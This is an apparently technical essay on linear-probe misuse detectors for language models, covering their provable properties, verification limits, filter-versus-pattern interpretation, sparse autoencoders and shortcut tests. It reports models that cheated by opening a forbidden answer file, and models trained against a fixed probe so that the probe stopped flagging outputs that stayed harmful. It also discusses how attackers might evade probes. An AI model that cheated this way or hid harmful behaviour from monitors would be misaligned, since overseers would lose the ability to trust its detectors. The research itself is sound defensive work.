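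In November 2026 Goodfire went further and used a probe during training. According to Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the models were given math problems, a file with the answers, and an instruction not to open it. Under ordinary training they learned to look almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalize the cheating. So far it has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. A probe used this way changes the model, whereas Alain and Bengio had in mind a thermometer that only measures it.

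## What can be proved about a probe, and where the proof stops

Once a builder has fixed the weights and the threshold, a linear probe is a short formula, and several facts about it follow from the formula alone. These facts hold for every possible activation, including ones the model has never produced. To illustrate them, suppose a probe has two weights, w = (3, 4), with b = −5 and a threshold of zero, and a request produces the activation h = (3, 4).

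### What follows from the formula

The score is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 − 5 = 20, so the probe fires. The first entry contributes 9, the second 16 and the offset −5, which together make up the whole score. The entries contribute independently, so raising the first by 1 always adds 3 to the score, whatever the second is. In a deep network, the effect of changing one input usually depends on the others. This arithmetic does not establish what the first entry means.

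The formula also gives the smallest change in the activation that would flip the verdict. Changing h by δ changes the score by w·δ, and a change of a given length lowers the score most when it points directly against w. The distance to the boundary is therefore

$$\frac{|s|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = \frac{20}{5} = 4$$

The change (−2.4, −3.2) has length 4 and takes h to (0.6, 0.8), which scores 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. No shorter change can bring the score down to the threshold. This distance is a better measure of safety than the score, because multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 200 but leaves the distance at 4 and every verdict the same.

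People who verify neural networks usually limit the change in each entry instead of the total length of the change. If each entry can move by at most ε, the score can fall by at most (3 + 4)ε, so the verdict stays the same for any ε below 20/7, or about 2.86.

By the same algebra, the probe cannot detect changes at right angles to w, because they never affect the score. For example, moving from (3, 4) to (7, 1) is a change of length 5, longer than the distance to the boundary, but the score is still 21 + 4 − 5 = 20. An activation with 4,096 entries has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w.

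### Checking how the builder fitted the probe

An auditor can also check that the published weights come from the stated training data, because regularized logistic regression has only one best w. The total logistic loss is convex, so its value halfway between two settings is never higher than the average of its values at the two. The penalty λ‖w‖² is strictly convex, so its value halfway between two different weight vectors is always lower than the average. Two different weight vectors therefore can't both be best, because the one halfway between them would be better. The best b is also unique if the data contain both positives and negatives.

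The auditor can refit the probe and compare, but there is a quicker check. At the optimum, the slope of the objective is zero in every direction, which gives

$$w = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i y_i\, p_i\, h_i$$

where y_i is +1 or −1 as before and p_i is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for example i. The auditor puts the published weights into the right-hand side and sees whether the same weights come out. If b is the best offset for those weights and the two sides differ by a vector of length 0.01, the published weights are at most 0.01 away from the true optimum.

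This equation also shows how much each training example contributed to the probe. If the probe estimates a 10% chance of error on one example and a 0.1% chance on another, the first counts a hundred times as much.

The check requires the original activations, labels and λ, and it works only for probes fitted in this way. Kramár and colleagues instead ran an optimizer for 1,000 passes over the training data, on an objective with no explicit penalty. Without a penalty, there is no best w if the probe can separate the training examples perfectly, because making w longer always reduces the loss. To verify a probe trained like theirs, an auditor has to repeat the whole run with the same settings.

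Anthropic's 2026 probe is outside the guarantee for a different reason. Its loss gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. In a harmful exchange with two tokens, one of which scores 0, the loss climbs from near zero to about 0.88 and then drops back towards 0.69 as the other token's score falls from a high value. A convex curve cannot rise and then fall, so the loss is not convex, and different starting points might lead to different values for the probe's weights.

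### From activations back to text

All these results are about activations, but users supply text. Write g(x) for the activation that the language model computes from a text x. The detector that a user actually faces is

$$s(x) = w \cdot g(x) + b$$

and g contains every layer of the model below the probe. Changing one word of a request might move the activation by 0.1 or by 10. If someone could prove that a one-word change never moves it by more than 1.5, the distance of 4 would guarantee the verdict against any two such changes, which together move it by at most 3. But the figure of 1.5 would have to come from a proof about g. The probe's weights contain no information about it.

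Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied small classifiers whose inputs are sentence embeddings, vectors that a language model computes for whole sentences. A verification tool can prove that such a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region of the vector space. However, only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a typical region correspond to real sentences, and nobody can run the embedding backwards to find those sentences. Their paper, *NLP Verification*, calls this problem the embedding gap. Larger regions contain more new sentences but are harder to verify.

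Regions based on language worked better than purely geometric ones. Each was a box drawn around the vectors produced by rewriting a sentence in many ways. These boxes were easier to verify and contained more unseen sentences.

But a box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. In one example, a language model rephrased a sentence asking whether the user is chatting with a human, but its version asks whether someone enjoys conversation. If the vectors for both sentences lie in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get the second sentence wrong.

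With a linear probe, the region can be tighter than a box. The ideal shape is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the rewrites, but Casadio and colleagues considered it too hard to compute in many dimensions. A linear probe can be checked without computing the hull, because a linear score is always lowest at one of the corners. If the probe flags each of 100 rewrites, it provably flags every weighted average of their activations too. This proof requires no computation beyond scoring the 100 rewrites, but a new rewrite's activation may lie outside the hull, where the proof doesn't apply.

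### Proofs about whole networks

Proving something about g itself requires formal verification of neural networks. The user gives a verification tool a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool then searches for a proof that the output meets the condition for every input in the range, or for an input where it doesn't.

The difficulty comes from the nonlinear steps. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Once the tool has fixed each ReLU's state, the remaining problem is linear and easy, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

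Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given condition is NP-complete. Their proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (A + B + C))$$

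equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise, and a network can calculate it with a single ReLU. The results for n clauses add up to n only if the choice satisfies all of them. So a tool that could quickly check any ReLU network could also quickly solve any 3-SAT problem, and nobody has found a method that does this.

That is the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. One property they tested was that if another aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower, the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.

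We can write down such a condition because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can state a comparable range of inputs for "requests for help with a cyberattack". If someone could, that range would itself be a hand-written rule, and the probe would be unnecessary. So even an unlimited verification tool could not prove that a detector catches harmful requests. It could prove narrower claims, such as that a verdict stays the same under certain changes of wording.

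Leading tools rely on bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits for the values in each layer. The limits are exact for a linear probe's score, as with ε above, but in a deep network they can get looser with every layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference both lie between −2 and 2. Adding these two results gives 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that treats them separately gives limits of −4 and 4.

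More careful methods track such connections, but they need a lot of GPU memory. If the limits are still too loose to settle the question, the tool has to split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, shows what the tools can handle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the same sizes for these networks in both years:

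| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifier on embeddings | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The vision transformers are the closest to language models in architecture, but their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that tools might be able to verify them. The sentence classifier is the closest to a probe because its inputs are embeddings from a language model, Sentence-BERT. The proofs start from these embeddings, so they don't cover Sentence-BERT itself.

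The best tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Progress could be fast, since a two-person team built the runner-up in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. But the tools also make mistakes, and one unfinished newcomer gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, partly because of a last-minute bug. Ladner and colleagues therefore have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs along with their verdicts. The proof for a linear probe is a line of arithmetic that anyone can check.

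*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) reported end-to-end verification of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The verification allowed every entry of the input vectors to shift by about 0.001 to 0.002. That is 3% to 7% of the shift needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbor, so the verified region contains no text other than the original.

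The results for deeper layers are also not strict proofs, because they depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. However, a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none.

Llama-3.3-70B, on which Tyagi and Heimersheim tested honesty probes, has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. A probe on a middle layer needs only the lower half of the model, but that half is still about 280 times the size of GPT-2 small. A probe may therefore be harder to verify end to end than a separate deep classifier, which can be much smaller than the model it protects. If verification tools ever work on useful text detectors, they will probably work on small classifiers first.

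### A probe as the last layer of a deep classifier

The last step of a deep classifier is commonly a weighted sum too, even in a language model that simply answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a request is harmful. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation h by that token's own vector u. Its preference for "yes" over "no" is

$$u_{\text{yes}} \cdot h - u_{\text{no}} \cdot h = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

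which is a linear probe with w = u_yes − u_no. An auditor can split this score into contributions and calculate its distance from the boundary. If the developers freeze the other layers and refit the last one with a penalty, the auditor can also prove that its weights are the unique best ones. Nobody would conclude that the deep classifier is therefore verifiable. A probe, on this view, is just the last layer of a deep classifier whose developers trained the lower layers for something else, and the exact results about w give it no advantage.

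As mathematics this is correct, so any advantage has to come from how the two detectors came about.

The builder of a linear probe on 4,096 entries fits 4,097 parameters, while fine-tuning a deep classifier can adjust billions. Statistical learning theory measures the flexibility of a type of classifier by its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. With two entries, a linear probe can produce all eight labelings of three points that aren't on one line, but it can't produce every labeling of any set of four points, so its VC dimension is 3. With d entries, the VC dimension is d + 1.

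A standard theorem then limits how much worse a probe can do on new data than in training. With n random training examples and VC dimension D, the error rate on new data from the same source is higher than the training error rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(D \ln\frac{2en}{D} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For D = 4,097, δ = 5% and 70,000 examples, about as many as in Anthropic's 2025 study, the limit is 1.46. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this guarantees nothing. With ten million examples, the limit is still 18 percentage points.

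Other theorems use the training examples' distances from the boundary instead of the number of weights. If nearly all n examples are on the correct side by at least γ, and no activation vector is longer than R, the limit is roughly 2R/(γ√n). With R ten times γ and 70,000 examples, the limit is about 8 percentage points. This is a real guarantee, but it is too loose for a safeguard, which needs a false positive rate of around 0.1%.

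A fresh test set gives a much tighter result. With 95% confidence, a detector's true error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of its error rate on 10,000 random examples that weren't used to build it. But this applies equally to any detector, including a deep classifier.

Overfitting also doesn't explain why the plain linear probe on Gemini failed on long prompts, since Kramár and colleagues saw little or none of it on their validation data. All of these theorems assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and attackers have good reason to violate that assumption.

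A better argument for probes is that the training labels never affect the layers below the probe. During fine-tuning, a deep classifier can develop new features that fit quirks of its training labels, such as a phrase that one generator of synthetic prompts overuses. A probe can respond to such a phrase only if the model already represents it along some direction. The activations in the equation for w also stay fixed, so an auditor who distrusts 50 training examples can remove them, refit the probe and see which verdicts change. With a fine-tuned network, the auditor would have to repeat the training, and the result could differ for unrelated reasons. Fixed activations therefore let an auditor trace the effect of the labels, though they don't show what the features represent.

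The argument fails if developers train the model against the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments with Mistral 7B and with a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refuses harmful requests. The researchers fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, then trained the models to lower the probes' scores. When they kept the probe fixed, the activations crossed the boundary but the replies stayed harmful. Every exact result about w still held, including the sum of contributions and the distances, but the verdicts were wrong.

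When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the replies became much less harmful. A newly fitted probe could separate harmful from harmless replies about as well as one fitted on the original model.

A probe also uses features that the monitored model computes, whereas a separate classifier has to compute its own from each request. An attacker can therefore look for wording, such as an unusual code, that the classifier misclassifies but the larger model interprets correctly. To evade a probe, the attacker needs an input whose activation scores low but still carries enough information for the model to write a harmful answer.

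How much this restricts attackers depends on whether the model must use the direction w to produce such an answer. The information could in principle lie in the 4,095 directions that leave the score unchanged. In the fixed-probe experiment, the model gave harmful replies with low scores, but only after training had changed its weights, and a user typing a request cannot change them. Builders have to attack a particular probe to find out whether text alone can produce the same result.

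## What the weight vector does and does not show

An auditor can calculate exactly how much each entry of an activation adds to a probe's score. But the entries with the largest weights may not be where the model represents harm, even if the probe has only two entries and never makes a mistake.

### Filters and patterns

In the earlier example, the first entry of an activation is the length of the text, plus 1 if the request is harmful. The second entry is just the length, and the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, but the second entry contains no information about harm. It gets a weight only because subtracting it removes the length from the first entry.

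Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they fitted linear classifiers to brain recordings and treated the weights as maps of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut out the wrong tissue. They distinguished a filter from a pattern. A filter is what the classifier multiplies the data by, so a probe's w is a filter. A pattern describes which entries in the data change when the signal changes, and by how much.

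For a single linear detector, one multiplication converts the filter into the pattern a:

$$a \propto \Sigma w$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and each entry of Σw is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's score. In the example, suppose that half of the requests are harmful, which gives the harm signal a variance of 0.25, and that length is unrelated to harm and has a variance of 4. Then

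$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is proportional to (1, 0). The pattern correctly places the harm signal in the first entry alone.

An uninformative entry can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes average 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and have the same average on the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2). Although the second channel alone cannot separate the classes, using it raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

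Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that the unwanted variation largely determines which way w points. If the second entry in the length example were twice the length, the best weights would become (1, −0.5), although nothing about harm has changed. If, in the original example, harm also raised the second entry by half a point, the best weights would be (2, −2), which point in the same direction as the original weights. Inspecting the weights can therefore reveal more about what the probe has to cancel than about what it detects.

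For a probe that separates two groups, the pattern turns out to be something familiar. If both groups vary in the same way around their averages, with covariance Σ_W, the ideal linear classifier has the weights

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

and multiplying these weights by the covariance of all the activations gives a vector proportional to μ₊ − μ₋. So the pattern is the difference of means, and a builder who fits a probe by difference of means is using the pattern as a filter.

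A probe's filter (its weights) and its pattern differ a great deal in real language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether copying an activation from the model's written reasoning would let the model recover the right answer. The pattern and the difference of means were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99 (1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle). The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama (about 73 degrees) and 0.23 for Qwen (about 77 degrees).

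The weights were also less stable than the patterns. The researchers fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The weight vectors of the two least similar versions were typically 33 to 35 degrees apart, while the patterns still had a cosine of 0.99, which is about 8 degrees. An auditor may therefore prove that w is the unique best solution for its training data, even though slightly different data would have produced a noticeably different w.

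The pattern is a better guide than the weights, but a probe's pattern is still a list of unlabelled numbers, because an entry of an activation has no fixed meaning, unlike an electrode, which has a location on the head. The pattern also includes everything that varies with the score in the data. If the harmful requests also use more alarming words, the pattern mixes harmfulness with alarming wording, and no formula can separate them. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) caution in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* that an inaccurate detector also has an unreliable pattern.

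### Large weights on directions that barely vary

The weight on length in the example is at least useful, but other weights can be large by accident. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain in *Pretty Linear Liars* how this happens in regression probes, which predict a number, such as a year of birth, instead of a yes-or-no label.

Their derivation starts by rotating the activation space so that its axes are the principal components, directions along which the activations vary without being correlated with each other. The fitting problem then splits into a separate small problem for each direction, which is to find the weight w that minimizes

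$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

where z_j is the position of example j along that direction, f_j is the number to predict, and λ again sets the penalty on large weights. (Regression with this penalty is called ridge regression.) Setting the slope to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where σ² is the variance along the direction and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. In a finite sample, even a direction that has nothing to do with the target has a small accidental covariance with it, typically around σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σ² gives an accidental weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

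Suppose there are 10,000 examples and σ_f is 1. One direction has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so it gets a weight of 0.05. Another has a standard deviation of 0.001 and is unrelated to the target, but by chance it gets a weight of around 10, which is 200 times larger. With λ = 10,000, the first weight falls only slightly, to 0.0495, while the second falls to 0.00001.

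The accidental weight barely affects the predictions. A weight of 10 on something that varies by 0.001 typically moves the score by 0.01, whereas the real signal moves it by 0.5. But w now points almost entirely along noise, so anyone who took it as the model's direction for birth years would be badly wrong, even though the probe predicts well.

Emneby and colleagues looked for this effect in two networks. The first was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor of this process tracks the probability of each state, so they could calculate what the network should output after any change to those probabilities. The second was Llama-2-7B, which completed the phrase "was born in 19" for the names of 8,000 people.

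A direction in Llama was tested by taking the activation for one person and replacing its component along that direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, the birth decade it predicts should change to the second person's. The reference was a direction found by distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to do well on this same test.

| Network | Direction | Error in reading the target | Error in output after the change | Angle to the reference |
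|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unregularized probe | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| | Alignment search | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unregularized probes read the target most accurately but were nearly useless for changing it, and even the best direction gave only partial control. In Llama, changing the activation along the unregularized probe's direction gave a squared error of 13.7, the same as leaving the activation alone. The output was therefore typically off by about 3.7 decades, compared with 2.7 for the ridge probe.

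Testing on new data doesn't reliably reveal that a probe has found a direction the network doesn't use. It did in Llama, where the unregularized probe's reading error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.28. In the toy transformer, the unregularized probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences, but changing the activation along the unregularized probe's direction did nothing. Someone who chose between the toy transformer's probes by accuracy would pick the wrong one for any purpose that depends on how the network works.

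As the regularization strength λ grew, the error in reading the target rose steadily, but the error after an intervention fell and then rose again. The ridge probes in the table are those with the lowest intervention error, so the researchers needed the causal test to find them.

These results don't apply directly to misuse probes. Misuse probes are classifiers, while the theory covers regression probes, and the experiments include only one language model. Builders usually regularize misuse probes, but they usually choose λ by accuracy, which may not give the λ that brings w closest to a direction the model uses. The probes on Gemini had no explicit penalty, though stopping training after a fixed number of passes can have a similar effect.

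Regularization also doesn't turn a filter into a pattern. In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues found that the weights of an unregularized classifier correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type, but the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. A moderate penalty removes accidental weights, but not the ones the probe uses to cancel real noise.

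### Changing the activation along w

A causal test of a misuse probe would work in the same way as the test on birth years. The tester adds a multiple of w to the activation of a request,

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

and lets the remaining layers run on h′. The probe's score rises by α‖w‖, but that follows from arithmetic and proves nothing. The informative part is what the model then writes. If w really is a direction for harm, pushing a request for a soup recipe along it should make a safety-trained model more likely to refuse. The tester has to state this prediction in advance, because almost any large change to an activation will change the output somehow.

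For the same reason, the tester needs a control. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) pushed three open models towards "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. Among questions that a model had been answering wrongly and inconsistently, the share it declined to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. A push in a random direction, matched for its effect on unrelated text, raised the share by 1 to 9 points, so only the increase beyond that is evidence about the "unknown" direction.

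The size of the change to the activations also matters, because extreme values can activate pathways that the model never uses on real text. A direction can then appear to control the output when it normally has no effect. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk in Llama by copying values from real activations.

If a probe passes the test, the later layers respond to its direction as its name would lead us to expect. This is evidence that the direction plays a part in the model's behavior, which even perfect accuracy would not provide. But it doesn't show that the probe fires on the right requests. If a model tends to refuse requests that merely sound alarming, a direction for alarming wording would pass the test even if it were labeled "harm".

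Passing the first test also does not show that the model depends on the direction. To test this, the tester must remove the component along w from the activations for harmful requests and check whether the model still recognizes them. This second test matters more for security because an attacker looks for a request that the model interprets correctly without using the direction.

Good detectors can also do badly on causal tests. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions,

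$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction makes full use of the covariance to cancel noise. As λ grows, it turns towards the plain difference of means. For each direction, the researchers measured how well it detected true statements or positive reviews, and how strongly it steered the model when they added it to the activation. They compared the steering effects at equal levels of disruption to unrelated text.

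In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best direction for detection was never the best for steering. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means, but the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means. On truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. On sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

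The length example shows how this can happen. Adding the filter, (1, −1), to an activation lowers the second entry by 1, so the text appears one unit shorter. The first entry rises by 1 despite the shorter length, so the harm signal must have risen by 2. Adding the filter therefore changes both the length and the harm signal, while adding the pattern, (1, 0), changes only the harm signal. The filter is better for reading activations, because length varies between requests and should not affect the probe's score.

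A misuse detector only has to read the model's activations, so it can be very useful without passing a causal test. Without that test, however, its owner cannot use it to argue about how the model works or to claim that an attacker cannot avoid the direction. The test becomes essential when developers use the direction to change the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire study, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier not to base its decisions on a picture's background. The difference of means worked better for this than the probes they tried.

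### Rewriting the direction in readable parts

Neither w nor its pattern has parts that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to supply some. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$h = c + \sum_j z_j d_j + e$$

where c is a constant, d_j is a direction in the dictionary, z_j is the strength of that direction in this activation, and e is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The strengths z_j are called latents, and nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, and the hope is that each one corresponds to a single feature.

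Substituting this expression into the probe's formula gives

$$s = (b + w \cdot c) + \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot e$$

so each active latent makes its own contribution to the score. In the length example, an ideal autoencoder would find one direction for harm, (1, 0), and one for length, (1, 1). With w = (1, −1), the harm latent has a weight of 1 and the length latent has a weight of 0. This is the correct reading of the probe, and nobody could get it from the two raw weights. It depends on the autoencoder having found the right directions.

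Another option is to fit a new probe on the latents. Tillman and Mossing did this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o (*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, 2025). Their autoencoder had about half a million latents, of which about 64 were active on a typical token. They took each latent's highest value on any token in each text, kept the latents that differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression on those.

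These probes generally beat ordinary probes on the last token's raw activation at detecting harassment, violence and wrong factual answers, but they did worse on film review sentiment when examples were scarce. Taking the highest value across tokens was crucial to the gain. The same step made probes on raw activations worse, so the gain came from combining latents with pooling.

The advantage of latent-based probes was less secure on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing tested harassment and violence probes trained on English on other languages, and tested probes trained on single messages on conversations. In two of the four cases, the latent-based probes generalized worse than ordinary ones. Two earlier comparisons they review found that latents rarely beat the best alternative. A suffix probe, which reads the activation after an added question, needed less data and generalized better.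 They also mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

The most promising result for readability is that ten latents were enough for competitive accuracy on harassment when training data was plentiful. A person could work through a sum of ten named terms in a minute or two. But each latent is a weighted sum of all the activation's entries, followed by a cutoff, which makes it a small linear probe without a label. Its name is a guess based on examples. An auditor would have to test ten names instead of one, which is progress if those names are narrower and easier to check than "harassment".

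The names also have to still apply after retraining. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model from several random starting points. They ranked the latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

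They traced this to a few extremely large values in the activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. Each run builds that direction from a different set of latents, and those latents dominate the ranking.

The same direction inflates the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, the share of variation it explains. An autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variation in the activations overall but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. A probe may well use the missing part, especially since fitting can put large weights on directions that vary little. An auditor should therefore calculate w·e on real requests before trusting a list of named contributions. If that term often determines whether the score passes the threshold, the list doesn't adequately explain the verdicts.

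To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But only 44–68% of latents recurred across the whole dictionary, so two auditors who each train an autoencoder could still break the same probe down into different parts.

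## Testing whether a misuse probe detects harm or wording

An auditor who cannot read a probe's inputs can still choose requests and see which ones the probe flags. The main danger is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the builder wanted to detect. If every harmful training example is a question and every harmless one is a command, a probe that detects questions gets a perfect score on that data, so fitting may produce that probe instead of one that detects harm.

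Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found strong evidence that probes for malicious requests rely on shortcuts. They recorded the last layer's activation at the last token of each request in seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They then trained a support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, on these activations. In a smaller check on one model, logistic regression behaved similarly.

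The requests came from seven public collections of malicious requests and four of harmless ones, with at most 500 from each. When the training and test requests came from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, together with one of two malicious collections, and tested them on three collections the probes had never seen. The ranges cover all seven models:

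| Malicious training set | Accuracy on familiar collections | Harmless Dolly requests flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 12–21% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 5–11% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. At the threshold used, flagging at random would have worked better. A badly placed threshold could explain the low detection rates, as it did when Tsatsos moved probes to new prompts, but it can't explain why the probe flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The form of the requests may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe that learned to flag questions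 would miss most of HarmBench's requests and flag many of the harmless questions in Dolly.

Five tests can reveal such a problem before a probe goes live.

### Word counts

The cheapest test is to train a classifier on nothing but the words of each request and see whether the probe does better. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which compares how common each word is in the two groups of training examples. With equally large groups, its score is

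$$s = \sum_j n_j \ln \frac{P(\text{word } j \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{word } j \mid \text{harmless})}$$

where n_j is the number of times word j occurs in the request. This is a weighted sum, like a linear probe's score, but anyone can read its inputs.

Suppose that "how" is six times as common in the malicious examples as in the harmless ones, "make" twice as common and "bomb" twenty times as common, while "bread" is four times as common in the harmless ones. If all other words are equally common in both, "how to make a bomb" scores 1.8 + 0.7 + 3.0 = 5.5. "How to make bread" scores 1.8 + 0.7 − 1.4 = 1.1, so a threshold of zero flags it too. The weights show why, since "how" and "make" together outweigh "bread".

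On familiar collections, a naive Bayes classifier using single words and short word sequences reached accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, so the probes' 98% on the same collections is very weak evidence that they detected anything beyond words. The similar accuracies don't prove that the probes used the same words as naive Bayes, because two classifiers can agree for different reasons.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison a rule by counting a probe's accuracy as evidence about the model's internal information only to the extent that it exceeds the best baseline. That baseline can be a word-count classifier or always guessing the most common label.

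How much a probe can improve on a word-count classifier depends on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks. On sentiment it reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a detector that used activations. Sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad".

Where word counts do as well as a probe, the builder could have used a detector with readable weights. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes a word-count detector for harmful model outputs whose heaviest weights were on words typical of tutorials in general. This detector also relied on a shortcut, but the researchers could find it by reading the weights, whereas with a probe they would have needed further tests.

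The baseline should also be tested on data from a new source. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, and they beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on that dataset. On OR-Bench, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the error bars overlapped for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Random labels

A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorizing each word's tag.

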